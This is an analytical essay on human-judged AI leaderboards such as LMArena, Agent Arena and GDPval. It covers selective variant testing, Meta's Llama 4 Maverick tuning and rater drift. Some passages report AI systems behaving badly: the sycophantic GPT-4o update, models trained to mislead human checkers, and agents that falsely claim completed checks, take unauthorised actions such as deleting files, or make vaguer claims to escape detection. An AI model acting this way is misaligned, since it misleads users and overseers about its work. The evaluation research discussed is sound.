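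Changes to the site can also affect some models more than others. After LMArena's redesign in May 2025, visitors could vote, then ask a follow-up question and receive answers from two new models. These models received the winning answer from the previous round as context. Including the follow-up votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model.

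## 2024 to 2025: models and companies that optimised for voters

Chen and colleagues studied how voters changed while the models stayed the same. Meanwhile, companies were tailoring their models to voters because a high place on Arena's leaderboard impressed journalists, researchers and other developers. A company could raise its score without improving its model's answers by testing many versions and publishing only the top result. It could also train a model on the questions Arena's visitors asked and the styles they liked.

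### The best of many variants

Every rating contains some luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. Suppose a company makes several variants of a model, and all have a true rating of 1300. Each measured rating misses the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 20 points on either side. If errors follow the usual bell curve, the highest measured rating will on average be:

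| Variants tested | Expected highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1300 |
| 2 | 1306 |
| 10 | 1315 |
| 27 | 1320 |
| 50 | 1322 |

No visitor would notice a 20-point lead, but on a crowded leaderboard it can be worth several places.

Votes cast after the selection gradually remove the bias, because the luck that helped a variant get selected doesn't carry over to new votes. If the first rating used 1,000 votes, another 1,000 would cut an expected excess of 20 points to 10, and another 3,000 instead would cut it to 5. The model's published rating would fall for weeks even though the model had not changed. This could explain some of the declines after launch that users take as proof that companies weaken their models.

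Real variants differ, so testing also finds ones that voters truly prefer. Suppose the true ratings vary around 1300 with a standard deviation of 20, and the measurement error is still 10. The highest measured rating among ten variants will then be about 34 points above the average. About 27 of those points are a real advantage with voters and 7 are luck.

Reiter (2025), who writes about evaluation methods, made the same point about chance when he discussed the companies' use of Arena, but he still considered Arena one of the best leaderboards for language models.

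### The Leaderboard Illusion

The extent of this optimisation became a public dispute in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site. The team started asking questions in November 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

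Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names. To identify the makers, Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker. A different three months might also have made another company look like the heaviest user.

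The team also tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can test two copies and publish the higher score benefits from chance differences.

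The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side, argues that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error, and that its result depended entirely on how much variation its designers assumed. The note also argues that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

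A simple calculation supports LMArena's estimate of how much luck raises the best variant's score. If a third of battles have no winner, 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents give a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 12 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the best of 27 would score about 18 points too high. Either error could move a model several places in a close ranking, but both are far below 100 points.

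The rest of the advantage comes from finding a variant that voters really prefer. That is harmless if every company can search equally widely and then releases the variant it tested. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which only one company searched, the best variant from a slightly weaker family of models overtook the only submission from a stronger one.

LMArena denied favouring any company. It said that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they made more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including those that handle images, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies had known they could test several variants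 at once.

In its first public answer, LMArena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies had released. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this because it did not address the main complaint, which was that a company could still test dozens of variants and publish the winner without disclosing how the others had done.

### Who received the data

Companies also gain information from the votes and prompts. Singh and colleagues used the battles involving each group's models to estimate that group's share of Arena's data.

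| Source of the models | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| All companies with closed models | 61.4% |
| OpenAI alone | 20.4% |
| Google alone | 19.2% |
| 83 models with published weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena said the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out those with published weights, such as Llama, and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The last two rows add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models count as open.

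Some models also appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately showed visitors the best models more often. This makes the site more pleasant to use, but it also gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead. Private testing adds to this effect. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

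The material is useful partly because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company that had prepared for December's questions would have met some of them again, although the argument for a public arena is that visitors keep asking new ones.

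To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
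|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the study's headline gain of 112%. The general knowledge scores did not improve, which is what one would expect if the model had learned to suit Arena rather than become more capable. But this was only one knowledge test, and the model could have become better at conversation without knowing more facts.

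LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the gain does not establish what would happen on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those of Arena's visitors. But that correlation came from models in general, and GPT-4o might rate a model trained on Arena data much more highly than people would. The experiment makes it plausible that companies can gain a lot from the data, but it does not measure how much they gain with human voters.

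### Retired models and new rules

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort a ranking when the questions change. In their simulation, model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on one kind of task but only a 20% chance on another. When D was retired before the second kind became common, B's rating included its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed, so the final ranking placed B too high and D too low.

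LMArena promised to list retired models publicly and to state clearly that every company could test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten at once, the site would mark the winner's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" label of September 2025 came from this idea.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and capping private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. Only tests of public models must run to completion.

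The label works well against scores inflated by luck, because fresh votes correct them. But if voters really prefer a variant's style, they will keep preferring it after release, at least for a while, so the label doesn't help.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for voters had become public a few weeks before the paper. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a model called Maverick and reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released the weights of a different version at the same time. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's small print described the leaderboard version as "optimized for conversationality".

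LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth with style control on. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

The drop from second to fifth is much smaller than the drop to 32nd. Style control adjusts only for length and formatting, and a chatty manner involves much more. The two versions may also have differed in answer quality, so the gap between their ranks does not measure the effect of style alone. Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the two versions wrote so differently.

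LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised to suit human preferences, and that it would tighten its own rules. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and looked forward to seeing what developers did with the open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed uneven early results on services that were still adjusting their software.

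Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules, and it had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. But a developer who chose Maverick for its rank could not download the version that was ranked. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him for this reason.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His position gives the remark weight, but *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's report on the interview, notes that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

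The released Maverick was a decent model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking when Maverick was released, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its 32nd place on Arena may have made it look weaker than it was, just as second place had made it look stronger. The two lists contain different models, though, so 15th and 32nd are not directly comparable.

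Arena now requires companies that want a score before a model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can run a new test.

### A handful of votes

Small advantages matter because many models near the top are almost equal. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In a set of 39,716 Arena votes with a winner, removing nine put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. Removing five votes in which Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72b-chat had beaten the second-placed version of GPT-4 pushed Qwen out of the top five.

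Upsets like these move Bradley–Terry ratings more than expected wins do. A model that wins a battle it had a 90% chance of winning ends up 0.1 wins ahead of its predicted total. If it had a 10% chance, it ends up 0.9 wins ahead, so the upset moves its rating about nine times as much.

Huang and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the votes whose removal would make the most difference. Removing nine votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 were also close. The first-placed one had won only 55% of their direct battles, and the confidence intervals left doubt about whether it was better. The study is mainly a warning against treating first place as proof that a model is better.

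The ranking on MT-Bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions and expert judges, was harder to change than Arena's. Huang and colleagues had to remove 83 of its 2,575 votes, or 3.2%, to change the leader. They think the better questions and judges may be responsible. But the leader had also won 63% of its battles with the runner-up, and a larger gap is harder to reverse whoever the judges are. Replacing the people with an LLM judge did not make the rankings harder to change in either dataset. On Arena's questions, removing four of the LLM's 34,297 verdicts was enough to change the leader.

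Careless voters are a more ordinary threat than missing votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are of poor quality, a model can move by up to five places in the rankings. If careless voters chose at random, the main effect would be to shrink the gaps between models, so a model that deserved to win 60% of its battles would win 59%. They do more damage if they share a habit, such as choosing whichever answer looks longer, because their mistakes then favour the same models. People can also vote dishonestly to help or harm a model, which is one reason Arena filters out voters with abnormal patterns.

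### When ChatGPT flattered its users

Leaderboards affect a company's reputation, and user ratings can shape the model too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

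OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained such updates. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

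An extra signal can change which answer wins, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5, even if nobody decided to favour flattery. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

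Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

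By the Sunday after the release, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but find it irritating by the tenth. OpenAI published no figures showing whether users in the A/B test later changed their minds. The complaints may have come from other people, since only a few of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had tried the update before its release.

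### Agreeable answers and convincing mistakes

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already reported in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. The models that companies train to predict human preferences did the same.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues then studied answers that were wrong but convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people between three and ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, so in terms of the verdict rule, only the perceived quality had risen. The rate at which people accepted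 wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

People may not object to agreement that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received agreeable answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Satisfaction surveys will not reveal this problem, because users prefer the answers that cause it.

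It is less clear how often Arena's visitors vote for wrong answers. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer had made up a quote from Dorothy in The Wizard of Oz. Surge sells human evaluation to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes from the public. The votes it disagreed with were also not necessarily wrong, because many questions have no single right answer.

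### When voters tire of a style

Gaming changes the answers and judge drift changes the judges, so one can undo the other.

Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes long, cheerful replies full of emoji. In spring, gaming the voters this way gives it 60% of the battles between the two and a lead of 70 rating points. By autumn, visitors have seen too many such replies, and it wins only 45%, which puts it 35 points behind. Neither model has changed, so the 105-point fall comes from drift in the voters' standards.

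A leaderboard might not show this clearly. If it combined equal numbers of votes from both seasons, the cheerful model would have won 52.5% and would lead by 17 points, which reflects neither season's taste. If the site had retired the model in summer, it would have kept its full lead. If its developer replaced it with one in the style visitors liked in autumn, the company could stay 70 points ahead all year, and nobody could tell from the ranking that voters' tastes had reversed.

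Nobody has yet found such a reversal among Arena's voters, whose preference for longer answers had hardly changed by 2025. Turing-test judges are a closer example. After models learned to write very informally to seem human, some judges came to treat that style as a sign of a machine.

This possibility also makes it harder to interpret the finding that voters grew harsher towards unchanged models. If developers had tuned the 2023 models to please that year's visitors, some later rejections could reflect a style going out of fashion instead of a higher standard. New visitors who had used other chatbots would be tired of that style too. Arena's early log does not include the rejected answers, so researchers cannot use it to tell the two explanations apart.

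## 2025 to 2026: new kinds of human-judged score

A vote on Arena records which answer a visitor preferred, not whether it was true. Since 2025, Arena has begun to check facts separately and to rank AI agents by what happens while people work with them. Other groups have switched from crowds to professionals, who grade whole pieces of work.

### Checked facts alongside votes

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking to its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena gives a simple reason: checking claims by hand is slow, so visitors may vote for an answer without noticing its errors. The new ranking works as follows:

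1. Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. A president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
2. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims that it has already verified.
3. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins on facts, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win.
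4. Arena fits one set of Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes and the factual results together.

If w is the weight given to facts, the chosen ratings are the ones that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factual results

plus a small technical term. The default for w is 25%.

Arena expects this weight to make it nearly impossible for an inaccurate model to come first, but that depends on how much voters like the model. Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against model B but scores only 30% on facts. The combined score is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30, or 52.5%. This cuts A's lead from 70 rating points to 17, but A would stay ahead unless its factual score fell below 20%. Facts matter more when the votes are close. With 52% of the votes, A would lose its lead if its factual score fell below 44%.

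Arena has checked more than two million claims and found that 87% of those in text battles were true. Voters' preferences were only weakly related to accuracy. When facts are given more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models fall or hold steady. Nearly every company's vote scores have risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more accurate. A company's rising vote score is therefore poor evidence that its models make fewer factual mistakes.

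Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on a visitor's standards, so the factual part of the score should resist judge drift. The other three-quarters still comes from votes. The fact-checkers are AI systems, and if Arena replaces them with better ones, the new ones may catch errors that the old ones missed.

Models can game the averaging to some extent. An answer with five claims, one of them false, scores about 80%. Adding five obvious truths raises the score to about 90%, even though the false claim remains. A model can also avoid making checkable claims. Under Arena's rules, an answer with no such claims ties with a truthful answer on facts and beats a false one. Arena relies on voters to punish unhelpful answers. They will probably punish evasive answers, but they may like padded ones, since they have long preferred longer answers.

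### What happens while people work with an agent

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, does without side-by-side votes. Visitors give a job to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search or a computer's command line, and the site scores what happens in the session. In one week, visitors set 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and planning. Arena began with five signals:

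| Signal | What counts as a good result | Depends directly on users' expectations? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task is "approve" rather than "disapprove" | Yes |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | Yes |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts its fix | Yes |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands to recover from a command-line error | No |
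| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | No |

Someone who has never seen an agent build a website may write "looks great" about a plain page that works. After a few months of seeing better pages, the same person may complain about the layout of a similar one. The first three signals would then get worse even though the agent's work was equally good. The last two would not, because whether a tool exists doesn't depend on the user's standards.

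These two signals have limits too. An agent can run every command without error and still build the wrong thing. Rising expectations can also affect the signals indirectly, because people who expect more give agents harder jobs, which produce more failed commands.

The signals based on users' reactions are easier to game. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT shows the risk of rewarding a model for praise. An agent can also score well on steerability by accepting a wrong correction. Arena found that agents sometimes push back in firm language but usually give in when the user insists.

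### Comparing agents without a vote

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so over many sessions each model should receive a similar mix of users and jobs. If one model then gets more approvals than another, the model is the likely reason. For each signal, Arena estimates what it calls a net improvement. In its simplest form, with M models, the calculation for model k is

net improvement of k = Ȳ_k − (Ȳ_1 + Ȳ_2 + … + Ȳ_M) / M

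Here Ȳ_k is the average result in sessions with model k, weighted toward recent sessions. The second part is the average result if every model were equally likely to be chosen. Arena calculates this separately for each signal, then averages across signals. Arena also designed the method to compare other parts of an agent, such as its tools or standing instructions, but the first leaderboards compare only the main language models.

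Suppose users approve 70% of model A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. The average is 60%, so A has a net improvement of 10 points. If users become stricter and every approval rate drops by 10 points, the average also drops by 10 points and A's net improvement stays the same. Random assignment removes drift that affects all models equally. It also removes evidence that users have become less satisfied, which Arena's "both are bad" votes had preserved.

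But drift may not affect all models equally. Users with higher standards may reject much of the work that was barely acceptable before and still approve the best work. The gap between A and C would then widen even though neither had changed.

Adding a model also changes the other models' scores. If a fourth model with 80% approval is added, the average rises to 65% and A's net improvement falls from 10 points to 5. The gaps between the older models stay the same, so they are safer to track over time than any single score.

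Giving recent sessions more weight keeps the ranking close to what current users think, as long as every model keeps getting new sessions. Suppose models A and B both had 70% approval in June, and Arena then withdrew A. All of A's sessions are old, so their weights shrink together and A's average hardly changes. If stricter users approve only 60% of B's tasks by December, A will appear 10 points better than B, although the two were equal when the same users judged them.

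### New definitions for old signals

Arena soon found problems with the signals. The original steerability score counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80%, while one that made two and fixed one would score 50%, despite making far fewer mistakes. On 30 September, Arena began to count every turn it could judge, so that getting something right the first time would also raise the score.

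On 12 October, a signal called bash reliability replaced bash recovery. The old score covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Its simple rules for detecting errors also made mistakes, such as counting a search that found nothing as a failure. An LLM judge now decides whether a command failed and whether the agent was at fault, and the score is based on failures per command. Many models' scores shifted because the counting method changed, even though bash errors do not depend on users' taste.

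Arena then made a broader revision on 18 November, updating its definitions and adopting a new scale. In August Arena (2026) had expressed overall scores as percentages, such as a net improvement of 12.19% for Claude Opus 5. The revised leaderboards use an index, with separate rankings for coding, other work and chat. On 22 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,487 on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), 107 points ahead of second place.

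The coding ranking lists task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability as its four signals, but not tool hallucination. Fable 5.2 came second on task completion, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its large overall lead must come from the other signals. At least two of those, praise and steerability, reflect users' reactions. A buyer who mainly wants finished work should look at the separate signals before paying for Fable 5.2, which cost about four times as much per task as the runner-up.

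The percentages from August and the index scores from November are not directly comparable. But Arena promised to publish past steerability and bash scores recalculated under the new autumn definitions, which would let researchers separate changes in the agents from changes in the scoring.

### Failures that users never notice

Users can't complain about a failure they don't notice. Arena describes agents that leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Bluffing is less common than openly leaving something unfinished, but more serious, because a satisfied user may approve the task and move on.

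In October 2026 Arena launched its Alignment Index to measure such behaviour, using about 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. It looks for three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent falsely reports that it has done something, such as running a check.

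Arena (2026) found that newer generations of models did better, but even the best still failed in these ways. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers.

A record of the session can reveal deceptive completions that users miss. Suppose an agent falsely says that it tested its code in 20 of 100 jobs, and users notice and disapprove in five of them. The approval score then reflects only five of the failures, while someone who compares the agent's reports with its commands can find all 20. If users later learn to check and catch 15, approval falls by 10 points, even though the agent behaves as before and the count from the logs is still 20.

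Logs are less conclusive about whether an action was authorised. Many users ask an agent to work independently, and deleting an old file may be part of the job or a serious mistake, depending on what the user wanted. The user knows this better than anyone reading the log, so a complaint can reveal a failure that looks harmless in the log.

Reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours, so software almost certainly labels most of them, as it does for bash reliability. An LLM judge's standards won't rise after it uses a better chatbot, but the verdicts can change when the operator replaces it with another model. LLM judges can also be biased towards their own answers, which Arena reported in September that they prefer 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, that model would choose them in 68%. Nobody has shown that the same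 bias affects the labelling of failures, but a judge might label too few failures by models from the same company.

An agent could also avoid some failures by being vague. "The code should work" is harder to call deceptive than "all tests passed", even if the agent ran no tests in either case. A developer could improve an agent's score by training it to make vaguer claims, without making its work more reliable.

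### Arena's customers

Arena earns money from the AI developers whose models it ranks. It sells them and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), this service began in September 2025 and reached annualized revenue of $30 million by December and $100 million by the following June. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if a few large developers stopped buying.

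*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October 2026 funding round valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. Both have also invested in companies whose models Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, defends the arrangement in *$100M in eight months*. He calls the platform "free and independent", says it works openly with AI companies, and compares voting on the site to taking part in a democracy. Arena argued in its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested. It said the world needed a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and presented itself as that party.

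The argument about fixed tests is a good one. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. There is no evidence that a customer's payments have changed its models' ranking. But Arena depends on the companies it judges, so it is not neutral in the way a publicly funded laboratory could be.

Gaming is a more immediate concern than favouritism. The 2025 dispute over private testing was partly about which companies received Arena's data, and a developer can now buy detailed analysis of what Arena's users like. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes with Mercor, Surge and Scale AI "for the same dollar". Those companies supply human judgments that developers use to improve their models. Arena's users therefore help to train models as well as rank them.

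In October, Arena's researchers described a way to train image models on five million Arena votes. The method raised one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard. That ranking reflects how closely the model matches the tastes of Arena's voters. People may like the new pictures better, but someone with different tastes could rank the model lower.

Arena also competes on its own leaderboard. Arena (2026) advertises that Max, a product that chooses a model for each request, matches the best models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. However, the company released the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, so outsiders can at least look for suspicious changes in rank.

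### Professionals grading whole pieces of work

An Arena visitor can't easily judge a legal brief or an engineering drawing. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, along with a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the human's version with a model's and pick the better one or call it a tie. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

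In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, the freelance benchmark that included the misshapen 3D bathroom. Evaluators judge the work as a client would, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

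Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested six models, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

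| Measure | Who judges | What they compare the AI's work with | Whether judges know which work is AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | Another professional's version | Nobody tells them |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators taking the client's side | What a paid freelancer delivered | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's own researchers | The standard for its employees | Presumably, since they ran the exercise |

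GDPval's blinding may weaken even if the procedure stays the same. Judges who use AI at work every day may recognise its style, as the frequent ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study did. A lawyer who recognises a model's phrasing may trust the brief less, or may look harder for invented cases. Closer checking could make verdicts more accurate, but it would also make them stricter than they were in 2025.

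If professionals simply demanded better work, GDPval's scores should change little, because judges compare the model's work with a human's. Their preferences could still change if they began to value different things. Suppose the human's report has a better argument and the model's has more thorough references. A judge who starts to care more about references may switch to the model's report, even though neither report has changed.

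The freelancer's work gives the Remote Labor Index a similar anchor. However, a client also has some idea of what is good enough, and an evaluator with rising standards might reject work that matches the freelancer's. This would lower the score, so it cannot explain the increase from 2.5% to 41.3%. More lenient evaluators could raise the score, but probably not by that much. Careless inspection is a more realistic danger as the work improves, because a wrong measurement in a convincing bathroom design takes longer to find than a misshapen bathroom.

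Epoch's grading has no such anchor. Its researchers give an absolute verdict, so if they expect more of their colleagues next year, the same report will score lower. A list of specific requirements helps somewhat, because "includes the cost of cooling" is less open to interpretation than "good enough to publish". But the researchers must still judge how well a report meets each requirement, and they can add new ones.

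The scores also depend on whether professionals use AI themselves. Suppose a model's work has a quality of 7, a freelancer's old work has a quality of 6, and a freelancer who now uses AI produces work of quality 8. The model succeeds on a benchmark that keeps the old work, but a client choosing today would still hire the freelancer. If the organisers replaced the old work with new work, the model would fail with the same output. Both scores would be correct, but the first compares the model with past freelancers and the second with the people it would have to replace.

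At Epoch, the comparison could change without anyone deciding to update it. If employees produce better reports with AI, managers will come to expect that quality. A model working alone might improve every year and still fall short of what an employee can do with the same model.

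## Methods for keeping human standards comparable over time

Epoch's researchers may expect better reports next year, and their grading would not reveal the change. Examination bodies faced this problem long before AI developers did, because people mark essays and a pass is supposed to mean the same thing every year. Their two main methods are having markers score old answers again and reusing some of the questions.

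### Old exam answers among the new ones

Testing specialists use the term "rater drift" for judge drift, meaning a change in how strictly people mark. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), of the American testing organisation ETS, explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the usual check is trend scoring. A testing organisation has this year's markers score a selection of answers from an earlier year, ideally without knowing which are old, and compares their marks with the original ones. Because the answers are the same, a general fall in marks suggests that the markers have become stricter.

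Comparing the old and new marks can mislead, because the result depends on which old answers the organisation picks. Donoghue and Sgammato give an extreme example in which each answer gets a mark of 1 or 2. The second marking is so erratic that half the answers get each mark, whatever their first mark was.

| Old answers chosen | Average first mark | Average second mark | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
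| 50 marked 1, 50 marked 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 marked 1, 90 marked 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Markers became stricter |
| 80 marked 1, 20 marked 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Markers became more lenient |

The second markers behave identically in all three rows. Real markers are far more consistent, but their marks show a milder form of the same effect. An answer with a top mark may have had a generous first marker, and the next marker will probably be less generous.

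To avoid this, an organisation can have two people mark some answers in the first year. It then takes the answers that the first person gave, say, a 2, and compares the second person's first-year marks with this year's marks. If both average 1.8, the markers haven't drifted, even though both averages are below 2. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, only this kind of comparison detected drift reliably.

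An organisation that finds drift can correct for it by an amount based on the difference between the two groups' average marks, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. When the drift is worse, the organisation treats the question as a different one in each year, or drops it.

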